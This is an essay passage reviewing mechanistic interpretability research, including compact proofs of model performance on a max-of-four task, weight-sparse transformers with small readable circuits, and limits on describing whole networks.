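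The problem of defining simplicity therefore returns for the map that translates between network and algorithm. If any map is allowed, a match is uninformative, but if the map must be linear, researchers may miss information that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated the map may be. Their results do suggest a comparison, because simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed. But "simpler" here means that the map had fewer layers, so simplicity is again measured by counting parts.

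The theorem is less of a problem for functional interpretability than it first seems. It assumes that the network and the algorithm solve the same task, so they give the same answer to every input. Rival algorithms therefore describe different mechanisms but the same function, and a reader may use whichever is easiest to follow. The theorem becomes a problem when researchers have checked only some inputs and use the algorithm to predict the network's answers to the rest, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists. They then need the match between the network and the algorithm to be evidence that the network works this way, and a match that depends on an unrestricted map is not evidence of that.

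### Which explanation is simpler

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two teams that analysed the same algorithmic task and produced mechanistic explanations that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. It proposes choosing between explanations by the virtues that philosophers of science look for in theories, with simplicity among the most important.

They consider three measures of simplicity: parsimony (the number of things an explanation refers to), conciseness (its length in bits) and Kolmogorov complexity. These can rank explanations differently. Suppose a researcher describes a network's internal state by naming the features active in it, chosen from a dictionary of possible features. One explanation names a single feature from a dictionary of about a million, which takes 20 bits. Another names two features from a dictionary of 256, which takes at most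 16. The first is more parsimonious but less concise.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that conciseness worked better than parsimony for explanations of this type, partly because it gives a principled way to choose the size of the dictionary. But they define an explanation's length relative to a background theory, so the length depends on what one already assumes, as with Harman's symbol $. They call the right measure of simplicity an open question.

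### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a more concrete measure of understanding. They reasoned that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input. The less work a proof takes and the higher the accuracy it guarantees, the better the understanding behind it.

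Researchers trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one layer and, going by its dimensions, 8,320 parameters. They found that the network uses a simple mechanism, giving each number a weight and copying the number with the most weight. The weight becomes about 3.4 times as large each time the number goes up by one. The copying can fail only when the largest number is below about 7, which happens in roughly one list in 7,000.

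Gross and colleagues used this account to write proofs that avoid checking most of the 64^4 (16.8 million) possible lists. For example, they showed that a network that is correct on the relevant lists with at most three different numbers is also correct on the rest, so checking those lists is enough. Wherever the account leaves something out, the proof has to use the worst case. The table gives approximate results for four of their 102 strategies, averaged over the 151 networks.

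| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it tries every list) | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| The network's division into parts | 34 million | 95% | 16,000 |
| The rule that larger numbers get more weight | 2 million | 70% | 8,000 |
| A rougher version of that rule | 2 million | 32% | 4,000 |

The last column shows how many numbers one would still need to describe the function completely if the proof's assumptions were true. Without any understanding, one would need a full table of 64 output scores for each possible list, or 2^30 entries in total.

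This measure is precise, needs no human participants, and penalises explanations that are wrong. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was better for networks whose weights followed the simple rule more closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the approach promising because it accounts for both accuracy and simplicity.

However, the measure gives two numbers, the length of a proof and the accuracy it guarantees, instead of one. An empty proof can guarantee an accuracy of 0%, so someone has to decide how much guaranteed accuracy to give up for a shorter proof. The measure also underestimates what people understand. The sentence "it returns the largest of the four numbers" is easy to understand and true for 99.9% of lists, but the shorter proofs guarantee an accuracy of 70% or less.

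Gross and colleagues attribute much of this gap to noise. The network contains many small terms that have no clear function and hardly affect its output. A proof must allow for the worst case, in which these terms all add up, and the resulting error can be far larger than the real one. There may often be no short explanation of why the terms don't add up. If so, people can understand what a network does without being able to prove it, and the length of a proof measures how well they understand the mechanism rather than the function.

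### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can train networks whose mechanisms are easier to read, instead of looking for simple descriptions of ordinary networks. Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

They tested these networks on 20 simple tasks in which the network chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform the task when they froze every unit outside it at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. For example, the circuit that closes a string with a single or double quotation mark has 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records its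 type, and a later component copies the type to the end of the string.

These circuits describe only a small part of what the networks do. Gao and colleagues interpreted three of the 20 by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple and spending about a day on each. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections, 32 of which are not used for this task. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and components that the simplified account leaves out add another 1,217.

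Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks with the same ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect this method to produce a readable version of the most capable models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses networks with about 416 million parameters, of which at most 90% are zero, leaving at least about 42 million non-zero. These networks only predict steps in computer-checked proofs.

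In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues improved both by making the network larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same. This is a problem for measures based on description length, because the larger network takes longer to describe even though its circuits are easier to read. Each time the number of possible positions doubles, specifying where the weights are takes about one more bit per non-zero weight. Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by the number of connections in a circuit, and accept that this doesn't fully capture what people mean by the word.

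A circuit shows what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in another. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tried to explain single weights across all the kinds of text a network was trained on. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the network's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". They accepted a rule if it applied to no more than half of all positions in the text and accounted for an average of at least 75% of the weight's effect in passages the language model hadn't seen.

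By this test, they could reliably explain 15% of the non-zero weights they sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' networks and 9.6% from another sparse network, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% for two ordinary networks. This is a clear improvement, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights in the sparse networks still lack a reliable explanation. The rules also show only when a weight matters, not what it does to the prediction or how it works with other weights. Counting the zeros as explained would greatly inflate these results. If 99% of a network's weights are zero, explaining 15% of the rest brings the total above 99%.

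Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. They trained a five-layer network on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories created with GPT-4 (Eldan and Li, 2023). In each layer, they restricted a set of 8,192 neurons so that only 8 could be active at a time. To measure how interpretable these neurons are, they had a language model describe each one from examples and then use the description to predict when the neuron would be active. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary network that predicted stories equally well and 50% for guessing. But the ordinary network needed only an eighth as many of these neurons.

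They also looked for circuits behind single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the network gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons are enough to reproduce 95% of this probability, and one of them responds to hunger. But when the researchers switched off only these eleven, "eat" kept a fifth of its original probability, so the circuit isn't the whole explanation. For 14 of 15 other prompts, they found equally accurate circuits of at most 50 neurons, with a median size of 12.

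### How much of a network anyone can describe

Gross and colleagues' networks come closest to being understood as whole functions. One sentence gives their output for nearly every possible input, and the mechanism shows where to look for exceptions. But these networks are tiny, and the researchers knew from the training task what function to expect.

A sentence can describe Korznikov and colleagues' network, which continues children's stories, just as easily. That description applies to all the network's inputs, but a reader could use it to answer very few what-if questions. For example, it wouldn't help them predict which word would follow if Jack were tired instead of hungry. A circuit can help with such a question, but each circuit explains a single prediction, so a collection of circuits has the same weakness as a collection of local explanations. To understand the function, someone would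 have to find out how the circuits fit together across stories.

Kästner and Crook are more optimistic about large networks. They respond to the worry that nobody could examine all 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, by pointing out that the same patterns can occur many times in a network and that abstract descriptions are often enough. Their argument is a good reason to study mechanisms, since knowing that CLIP can mistake a label for an object is useful even if we don't understand the rest of CLIP. But it gives more support to the hope of learning important facts about a function than to that of understanding the whole function.

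Better methods may not remove this limit. Gao and colleagues think capable language models might perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. This seems unavoidable for some tasks. If a model can name the capital of every country, a complete description of its function has to include the capitals. People might still understand such a model the way they understand an encyclopaedia, by knowing what kinds of things it contains and how it is organised. The studies of sparse networks don't yet provide even this kind of overview for a whole language model.
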